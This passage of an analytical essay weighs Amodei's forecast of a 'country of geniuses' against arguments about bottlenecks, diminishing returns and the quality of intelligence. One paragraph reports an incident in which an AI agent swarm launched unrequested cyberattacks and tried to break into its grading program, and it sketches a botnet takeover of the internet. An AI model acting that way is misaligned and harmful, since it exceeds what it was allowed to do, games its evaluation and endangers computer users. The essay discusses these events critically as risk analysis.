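The figure of 10,000 biologists is a guess, and a larger number would mean a smaller increase in thinking and higher implied returns. But for any number close to that, the forecast is much less extravagant than it sounds, because Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up from hundreds or thousands of times as much thinking, by minds that are also more talented than any living biologist.

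A tenfold speed-up is consistent with returns that fall smoothly, as they do in the table, but also with returns that start high and drop to almost nothing once every useful experiment is under way. Amodei's remarks about an unavoidable delay fit the second pattern at least as well as the first. In that case, a country with a tenth of the population might cure diseases nearly as fast, and the last million copies could add little even if the country as a whole were very valuable.

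Falling returns also explain why Amodei did not expect self-improvement to change his forecast much. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help to build better AI, but that other factors would still limit progress in the rest of science. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it had become better at building its successors. Yet he still believed it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, now counted from 2026. These views are compatible if biologists spend most of their time waiting for results, because smarter AI copies would have to wait too.

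Outside science and medicine, Amodei expects intelligence to achieve less. He is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent technologies, because corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of new treatments stand in the way. He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace and democracy by default, since both sides in a conflict can use it.

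### From cures to threats

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeats his definition but this time uses the image to describe risks. He asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. The adviser would have to ask whether the newcomers were hostile, and whether terrorists or a dictator could use them. Even a peaceful country of this kind might cause mass unemployment or change the world so quickly that it became unstable. Amodei thinks a competent official might call such a country the most serious national security threat in a century.

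The press repeated this version of the image. Fortune (2026) opened its report with the security warning, and Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase in the essay. Quartz also described the systems as "coordinating flawlessly", which goes beyond Amodei's definition, where the copies collaborate only as people would. Amodei's own figures also vary. He writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each human one, though even that would be a large advantage over a rival.

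In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* described a swarm of AI agents that carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its performance. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would need to be very good at hacking, but its members would not have to be better biologists or novelists than anyone alive.

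In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that AI can do great good and great ill because it captures the power of cognition. Cures and threats may still need different returns to intelligence.

A cure has to get past most of the five limits. Cells must grow, trials must finish and patients must agree to take the drug. A cyberattack takes place almost entirely in software, which responds quickly, so an attacker can often test an idea within minutes. The attacker can also ignore the limit Amodei calls constraints from humans. When he listed it, he noted that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that an unaligned one belongs in a discussion of risks. Rules that would slow the country's medical research would therefore do much less to slow its crimes.

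Slowness in the outside world can help an attacker, whereas it only delays a medical researcher. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. If a government needs months to agree on a response, a country that acts ten times as fast can use those months to prepare its next move.

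Other threats require returns to intelligence nearly as high as the cures do. To dominate the world with superior weapons, the country would have to design, test and manufacture them, and factories take time to build. When critics object that the geniuses would have no bodies, Amodei replies that they could take over existing robots, speed up robotics research or act through people they have never met. This is a good answer for sabotage and persuasion, but a weaker one for large-scale manufacturing. Mass unemployment, by contrast, might require no discoveries, because cheap copies of ordinary office workers could cause it.

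Defenders could use AI too, and Amodei expects it to be among the best tools against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. The outcome of a contest would then depend much more on how far ahead one side was, and on whether attack or defence was easier, than on how quickly either side could cure cancer. The country could therefore be dangerous even if the compressed 21st century is a fantasy, and a swarm's success at breaking into computers is weak evidence that a swarm could transform medicine.

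### Obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, at first found Amodei's forecast for science amazing, but on a second reading he thought much of it was wishful thinking. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he predicts that current trends will produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He argues that people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a scaled-up good student. Wolf himself was an excellent student who could guess what examiners would ask, but he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. He told Fortune (2025) that the hard part of science is asking the question, and that the answer is often obvious afterwards.

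Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but he questions whether the copies would be geniuses, since developers train and test models on questions that already have answers. He describes the models of the time as filling in gaps between things that people already know. He proposes testing instead whether a model can challenge its own training data, make bold proposals from small hints and ask questions that open up new research. Ideally, the test would use a recent discovery that the model had never seen.

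Amodei could answer that such yes-men would not meet his definition, since he counts creativity as part of intelligence and expects the virtual biologist to invent its own methods. This reply defends the forecast, but the disagreement is then about whether anyone will build powerful AI as he defines it. Wolf's objection would be a reason to expect a very large and fast staff of excellent students instead.

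Amodei and Wolf interpret the history of CRISPR differently. Amodei thinks people were slow to connect facts they already had, and that a mind with all of biology in its memory might connect them sooner. Wolf sees a paradigm shift, in which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier asked whether something known as an immune system could serve a completely different purpose. Wide knowledge and many attempts would help a great deal if Amodei is right, but if Wolf is right, they would help only if some of the copies were inclined to ask such questions.

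Wolf's claim that language models had not generated any new knowledge was about the models of early 2025. By January 2026, Amodei reported that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. This weakens Wolf's description of what models can do, but not his main point. He had predicted that AI would soon find at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he did not consider that an Einstein-level achievement. He thought such an achievement in mathematics would be closer to connecting two unrelated fields and so opening up a new area of research.

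### Where extra genius is worth most

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, take Amodei's geniuses as given and ask which questions they should work on. Their model in *Genius on Demand* (2025) places all questions on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. The further a question lies from the known answer, the less that answer reveals about it. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, so the value of their work falls steadily with distance *d* and reaches zero at a distance *q*. Geniuses work out an exact answer to any question, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. The value of an answer is therefore

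1 − *d*/*q* for a routine worker, up to distance *q*, and 1 − η*d*² for a genius,

where η measures how costly new knowledge is to create. Suppose that *q* is 0.25 and η is 3. Close to the known answer, at a distance of 0.05, a genius adds only 0.19 to what a routine worker would achieve. At the boundary where routine workers have to give up, the genius adds 0.81. At the far edge, a distance of 0.5, the gain falls back to 0.25 because the work has become so hard. Scarce geniuses should therefore start at or near the boundary of what routine workers can handle.

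Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. At first, managers leave routine workers where they are, the AI takes over the moderately difficult questions, and human geniuses move to the most distant ones. Later, managers reassign everyone, and AI may displace routine workers completely. The human geniuses keep the most distant questions because AI in this model is no better than they are at creating new knowledge, an assumption that conflicts with Amodei's definition. If AI were better, an unlimited supply of AI geniuses would take every question in the model, including the hardest. Garicano (2025) comments in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that the data so far are mixed on whether AI is displacing workers in this way.

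With the same numbers, returns can also run out. The average value per question is 0.25 with routine workers alone and 0.75 with enough geniuses to answer every question. The first genius adds a lot, but once every question is answered, a million more copies add nothing. The model leaves out two things that matter in biology. It understates the returns because it ignores how one answer can help with others, as when a tool such as CRISPR makes thousands of later questions easier. It also ignores the time spent waiting for experiments, and so overstates the returns in a laboratory.

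There are also economic reasons to think that genius may not be the scarce input. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising work by Agrawal and Gans, writes that the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed demand. A persuasive plan can fail because a firm has poor data or uncooperative staff, so firms will need trials to find out which plans work. Amodei accepts that constraints like these would matter at first, but he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time.

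The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that output per person in the world's leading economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers. This is a good reason to doubt that one more great invention will transform growth. It is a weaker argument against Amodei's "country of geniuses", because none of those inventions could do research or copy itself. It is also weak evidence against his medical forecast, since a cure for Alzheimer's disease could spare millions of people without raising growth much.

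## The case that waiting and serial steps set the pace

Amodei expects experiments to slow his geniuses down, yet he still forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology. Other writers think waiting matters much more than he allows. They disagree about whether the fast minds would wait for cells, customers, colleagues or governments, but their arguments use the same arithmetic from computer science.

### Amdahl's law

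The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some steps of a program cannot run side by side. The same reasoning applies to fast minds. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, and that nobody can speed up a share *s* of it. The rest, 1 − *s*, runs *k* times faster. The job now takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

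speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. This is Amdahl's law. The results below are for a mind that has to wait for part of a job.

| Share of the time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 50 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 500 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
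| 1% | 34 | 83 | 100 |

In the middle row, once thinking is 50 times faster, waiting takes up 85% of the remaining time. Making the mind another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.8, while halving the wait would raise it to 14.7, so a fast mind should put much of its effort into finding ways to wait less. The formula treats *s* as fixed, but *s* only describes how people do the job now. Much of the disagreement is about how far a clever worker could reduce it.

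The law also concerns only how soon a given job ends. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. If extra thinking creates no extra waiting, a mind that spends a tenth of each day waiting and thinks at 50 times human speed for the rest gets through 0.1 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.1 ordinary days of work in one day. It could use the extra thinking to plan each experiment more thoroughly, or to work on a second project while the first one waits. Amdahl's ceiling therefore matters much more to a patient who needs one particular drug soon than to a company with hundreds of projects.

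### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, writes that "not much" would happen on the day after a superhuman AI appeared. The title is a word he coined for the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. The essay opens with a contrasting scenario, popular among people who expected a technological singularity, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

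Kelly argues that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Producing them takes experiments on living things, which run for days, months or years. Like Amodei, he also points to particle physicists, who need data from accelerators. He still hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would. He objects to the idea of instant results, which Amodei also rejects.

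One step of the scenario Kelly mocked has since proved easier than he implied. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods, which can take months or years for a single protein. But AlphaFold had learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about five decades, so the computation that replaced new experiments depended on many earlier ones.

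Kelly also answers the suggestion that an AI could simulate a cell and run the simulation very fast. He replies that somebody would have to test the simulation against real cells, and that test runs at the cells' pace. This is a good reply for the early tests, but once a simulation has passed enough of them, researchers can use it in place of many later experiments, so most of the waiting comes at the beginning.

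### A drug trial

Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend three years designing it, analysing data and writing documents, four recruiting patients for trials, and three following those patients to see how they fare. If the researchers thought 50 times faster, the design, analysis and writing would take about three weeks. The medicine would still take a little over seven years, so development would be only about 1.4 times faster.

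Fast minds could then try to shorten the trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that worked twice as well would need a quarter as many. If patients joined at the same rate, recruitment would take one year instead of four, and the whole project would take about four years. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's remark that trials take so long because most drugs barely work. But shortening trials this way requires a better drug, which speed alone may not provide.

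They could also run trials side by side. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If a company tested such drugs one after another, at seven years each, it would wait 70 years on average for a success. Testing ten at once gives it a 65% chance of at least one success within seven years, if it can find and pay for ten times as many patients. Choosing better candidates also shortens the wait. If half of them worked, the average wait would be 14 years even with one trial at a time.

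None of this shortens the three years of follow-up needed to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that time. Doctors can avoid the wait only if an earlier sign can stand in for the result. Cholesterol levels are now used this way for some heart drugs, but only after long trials showed that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks. The replies to Amdahl's law therefore support a large gain for medicine as a whole but only a small cut in the minimum time to develop a single drug.

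### Skills that need practice

Tom Reed argues that acquiring skills, like gathering facts by experiment, depends on slow contact with the world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed (2026) denies that AI systems that automate AI research would quickly become superintelligent at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests while learning little about the tasks the tests are supposed to represent.

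He starts by observing that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most valuable tasks, he says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task step by step. A model can read many biographies of presidents without learning how to win an election. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

Reed considers three ways around this problem. A model might learn from far fewer examples, but he replies that this does not help if no relevant examples exist. Developers might simulate the task, but then they need a way to tell whether success in the simulation carries over to the real task. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. A simulation of a market would also have to contain preferences that customers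 reveal only when someone offers them a product. Finally, the AI might develop a superb method of learning on the job and use it once it leaves the data centre. Reed doubts that it could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. He admits that part of his case is a guess.

His first reply is stronger against today's models than against imagined humans. A capable graduate can start a job without any record of how her predecessor did it and become competent within months. A copy that learned as well as she does would need access to the job but not a data set, and it would still learn at the job's pace. For example, a negotiator who thinks 50 times faster than her rivals but meets them once a week gets feedback from only one meeting a week.

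Numbers help more than speed here. If a thousand copies each attended one meeting a week and pooled what they learned, they would learn from as many meetings each week as one copy would attend in about 19 years. But people would first have to let them into a thousand negotiations, which supports Reed's conclusion that broad skill comes from wide use in the economy.

### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that such wide use will come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to it, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society. They compare AI to electricity and expect its profound effects to unfold over decades.

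Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates this with a new language model. Training the model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. Their example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

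In 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan uses these figures to illustrate the gap between adoption and effect. In his slides, he also describes a feedback loop in which slow adoption delays innovation, because developers need to learn from real use to improve a product. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

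Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improving AI to escape these limits, since an AI cannot remove an obstacle outside itself by improving its own design. This argument holds for a regulator's waiting period but is less convincing for a company's habits. A new firm built around AI can compete with an old one rather than persuade it to reorganise. Such competition would take time, but probably less than reform from within.

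Their thesis is also less about superintelligence than it may seem. They predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, and write that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view of their framework. So a data centre full of copies could outthink every human research group while the economy changed slowly.

### Weak links

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call a task a weak link if plentiful output from other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well other tasks can make up for the shortage. When σ is 0, extra output from one task is useless without more of the others, like extra wheels without more cars. Every task is essential whenever σ is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti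 mostly use 0.3.

They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now accounts for a share *c* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling, where 1 − *c* is the unaccelerated part. At σ = 0.3 the gains are smaller.

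| Tasks made infinitely productive | Gain in output at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the economy | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid labour, about a third of the economy | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent the automation of all thinking work that people do at a computer. It is a reason to doubt that a million fast copies would multiply output a millionfold. But the calculation holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out any machines the copies might invent to take over the remaining tasks.

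Their full model drops this restriction. Automation yields more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, and can eventually do every task, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in about 2060, which is not a literal prediction. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. If 5% of tasks stay with people forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

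The forecasts depend on uncertain estimates and assumptions. Jones and Tonetti estimated past rates of automation by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", and assumed from introspection that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but not his dates. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, whereas *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts it at 30% or more because automation comes earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The formula cannot settle the dispute because it does not specify how long any particular task will remain unautomated.

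Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some risks forward. Production requires every link to hold, so an attacker can stop it by breaking only one. This supports the earlier suggestion that a country of geniuses could be dangerous well before it could cure most diseases.

### Code written and code shipped

Fast minds should gain the most in software, because it responds so quickly. Software is also where researchers have the most data on what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job.

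*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. It combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. Each developer who adopted a tool was matched with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The table shows how output changed for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

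| Measure, from small pieces of work to finished ones | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180% while releases rose by only 30%. If commits measure the speed of coding and releases measure finished work, Amdahl's law implies that about 64% of the effort behind a release was not sped up. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. Demirer and colleagues fitted a more detailed model and found an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, unlimited code cannot make up for a shortage of people to check and assemble it.

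They also found that more new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them.

These results are strong evidence of a bottleneck, but its size is less certain. Counting releases may miss some of the gain, because a release with twenty new features counts the same as one with two. The data cover little of the software that companies write for their own use. Developers had also used the newest agents only briefly, so teams had little chance to reorganise.

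*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that did reorganise. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for company-wide changes, the researchers attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI. However, developers chose when to start using AI, and two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18%. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

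Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company did not slow down to let them catch up, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Open-source projects seem to have skipped review too, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people with AI help closed without explicit review.

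Under Amdahl's law, human review would have been the limiting step, and the company partly removed it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests some of the review had been unnecessary, but He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and do not cover how easy the code will be to maintain. If the reviewers had been preventing problems that take years to appear, the company has postponed some of the work instead of saving it. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code from before 2022, adoption raised output by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant.

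### A software project

An example shows how much such changes could matter. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 for writing and fixing code, 25 for waiting for reviewers, 10 for running tests, and 5 for a trial with users. If only the coding becomes 50 times faster, the project takes 41.2 days, a speed-up of 2.4. If AI copies also do the reviewing at 50 times human speed, it takes 16.7 days, a speed-up of 6. Splitting the tests across ten times as many machines brings it down to 7.7 days, a speed-up of 13 over the original 100 days.

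By then the user trial takes up most of the schedule. For a tool that only other programs use, the developers could skip the trial and finish in 2.7 days, making the project 37 times faster. Skipping it for a hospital's record system would be a serious risk. So in software, how much of the schedule can't be accelerated depends largely on how much checking people want. A drug company has far less choice, because patients' bodies determine part of its schedule.

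### The human share of the work

Even if AI does most of the work, people may still have to say what they want. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of *E* decisions. A share ν of them are novel, which means that the AI cannot guess what the person would choose and has to be told. People also spend some effort per decision on checking the results, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. If *v*, *c* and *d* stand for these three costs, the total human effort is

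(ν + *v* + *c* + *d*) × *E*.

Suppose a task involves 1,000 decisions, a tenth of them novel, and checking each decision takes 5% of the effort of making it. Ignoring the other two terms, the person does the equivalent of 150 decisions. Someone who used to make all 1,000 herself can become at most 6.7 times as productive, however fast the AI is. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort unless all four terms fall to zero.

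Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which already require some human effort for every decision. He also explains how each assumption could fail. One instruction from a person might settle many smaller decisions. Automatic tests or mathematical proofs could make checking take almost no human effort. An AI that learned a person's wishes during the task would need to ask less and less often, so human effort would grow much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but current systems do it only to a limited extent.

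The model assumes that people make all novel decisions. This is reasonable for someone using AI to build a product she has in mind, but not for Amodei's country, where the copies would make such decisions themselves. Liang excludes AI that pursues its own goals from the model. People could still choose to keep some of these decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to, and say that many limits on AI's power should lie outside the systems themselves. A company that followed this advice would accept a smaller speed-up in return for control over what its copies did.

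## The case that some insight cannot be bought with time or numbers

Waiting and checking limit how soon fast or numerous minds can finish a job, but another objection would apply even without those delays. The objection is that how well a mind thinks is separate from how fast it runs or how many copies of it exist, so some ideas would stay out of reach however long people of ordinary ability worked on them.

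### The fast dog

In 1993 Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, but added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. On this view, speed is still valuable, but it only lets a mind do more of what it can already do.

Real dogs provide some evidence that greater numbers cannot produce some kinds of insight. Several hundred million dogs are alive today, so together they live through a thousand years every minute or two, and none has ever proved a theorem. The dog example is only suggestive about speed. Dogs die after 10 or 15 years and pass on little of what they have learned, so nobody has observed a dog with a thousand years of memories. Most people would guess that such a dog would soon run out of things it could learn.

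Vinge thought people might face a milder version of the problem. He wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times human speed would reach that point in about a day of outside time. Vinge gave no evidence for this claim. A society can avoid the problem by bringing in new members, as human science has done for centuries, and a developer could start fresh copies and give them the old copies' notes.

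### Animals and missing talents

Bostrom argues by elimination that people achieve so much more than other animals because of the particular design of the human brain. The examples of elephants, whales and ants suggest that neither raw computing power nor social organisation explains the difference. A lack of teaching alone does not explain it either, because chimpanzees and dolphins remain far behind people even after intensive training by humans. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many distinctly human abilities, so these abilities do not require a large civilisation.

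Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has about a third as many neurons as a person's, so it may have less computing power for the kind of thought that matters here. And even an isolated band inherits a language and techniques that many earlier generations developed. The argument still makes a good case that brain design explains much of the gap between people and other animals, but it cannot show that a similar gap separates people from possible smarter minds. Bostrom says that people would become superintelligent if they gained new mental abilities as useful as complex language, but he cannot say what those abilities would be.

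His other argument starts from people who lack one specific ability. Besides amusia, he mentions autistic people who find social understanding very hard but function well in other areas. He infers from such cases that there may be talents that every human lacks. He suggests that a machine could have built-in support for engineering, programming or business strategy, much as people have built-in support for vision.

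The inference is plausible, but some deficits only make a task slower. A woman with amusia could identify a tune by measuring the pitch of each note and looking up the sequence. If she thought fast enough, nobody would notice the difference. Composing a good melody would be much harder for her, because she would need a way to tell which of her attempts were good.

Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could have written the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone. One hack with ten thousand years might do better than ten thousand hacks with a year each, since she could keep revising a single plan. But she would have the same difficulty as the composer, because revision only helps a writer who can recognise an improvement.

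### Whether more people means more geniuses

A larger population can improve quality because it contains more exceptional people, as on Bostrom's MegaEarth. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion doubted this, pointing out that there may now be 1,000 to 10,000 times as many composers as in the great days of Vienna, with better training, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. He blamed limited attention, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so the number whose work becomes widely known grows much more slowly than the field.

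Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist described this happening within a few years in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiments, researchers attached a few wires to a sheet and measured it. Later experiments needed large, perfectly clean sheets stacked with another material between them. Both explanations fit the counts, so the counts do not show that geniuses have become rarer or that extra people are useless. But they suggest that a population a thousand times larger would make far fewer than a thousand times as many great discoveries.

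Unless the developer trains them differently, a million copies of a model that performs like an average worker will all be average, with none of the outliers found among a million people.

### Why the argument cuts both ways

If quality is a separate dimension, a million ordinary minds would not solve every problem, and people who picture advanced AI that way may be underestimating it. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed only faster thinking. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to merge, copy and resize parts of themselves to suit a problem.

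Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made a related argument in 2008. He argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein, whom people tend to put at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, would be almost at the same point on a scale of all possible minds. An AI could therefore pass quickly from one level to the other and keep going. If he is right, a crowd of fast Einsteins is a misleading picture, because it assumes that the quality of thought stops improving at the level of the best humans.

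Yudkowsky's scale has its own weakness, because the distances on it depend on what one measures. If the measure is contributions to physics, Einstein is far above most people, who are level with chimpanzees. But his argument requires only that intelligence greater than Einstein's be possible, whatever the exact distances. That evolution has not yet produced it is weak evidence that it is impossible.

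Imagining fast humans is therefore a safer guide to what an AI could do than to what it could not. An AI that matched fast humans in every respect could do anything they could, but one that thought better might also do things they could not.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no being could surpass people except in speed and memory. He holds that people are universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that any other being can. He defended this view in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *David Deutsch*.

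Deutsch says the brain is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its hardware therefore limits thought only through speed and memory, and people could remove those limits, he argues, with the same technology that made some other mind faster or larger. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp concepts that people cannot, just as people grasp quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Deutsch answers that any special part of the brain needed for such a concept would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to the rest of the brain.

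Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind, but only after someone made intricate changes to its neurons. He and Vinge therefore agree that an unmodified animal, such as Vinge's dog, would gain little from speed. They disagree about whether many qualitative steps in intelligence lie above the human level or there is only one such step, which people have already taken.

Patel argued that ability comes in degrees. He suggested that a cat shows a limited form of creativity when it jumps onto a counter to pull down a door handle without ever having seen another cat do so. If so, human creativity might be greater but still limited. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for dealing with new surroundings, and that creating explanations or telling stories is a different kind of activity.

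Patel also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in cases of brain damage, such differences lie in what people have learned and want to learn. His example was a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel objected that identical twins who grew up in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests a physical cause. Deutsch thought some unnoticed trait might lead adults to treat the twins alike.

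Which of them is right matters less for extrapolation than one might think, because an exact copy of Deutsch's friend would have the same brain and the same interests. Running the copy a thousand times faster would give it time to learn Mandarin but would not make it any more interested in doing so.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes Deutsch's prediction that true AI will arrive in a single jump from something much less powerful. On this view, chatbots that imitate people better and better would be no closer to thinking. That is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement of language models, which, as Amodei reported, began to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Deutsch could answer that finding a proof is not the same as creating an explanation, but the distinction has become harder to apply.

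### Time, memory and the choice of what to try

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand with unlimited resources, real minds have limited ones. He accepts this, and gives the example of the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 61 quadrillion routes. If a mind could barely check them all, making it a million times faster would let it handle only 24 cities.

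Better methods achieve far more. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, using techniques that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. Trying every route would have taken too long at any realistic speed. Yet people invented those techniques, over about five decades, so Deutsch can also cite this example. A fast enough team of ordinary mathematicians might have found them in a week, if they were capable of finding them at all.

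Memory is a second limit. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that people cannot wipe and reload their brains. If so, limited memory restricts which theories a person can consider. Another participant argues that being able to run every computation is not the same as understanding what one computes.

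Paper and computers extend human memory, but they do much less to extend working memory, the information someone can keep in mind at one moment. Bostrom puts its capacity at four or five items. Suppose a theory has 20 parts and a scientist can think about four at a time. She needs at least 32 combinations of four to see every pair together and at least 285 to see every group of three, which extra speed makes easy. But if the theory makes sense only when six parts are in view, she can't understand it by going through combinations of four, however fast she does so. She would first have to learn to treat several parts as one, which is how people come to understand complicated subjects. This can take years of study, and someone has to find the right grouping.

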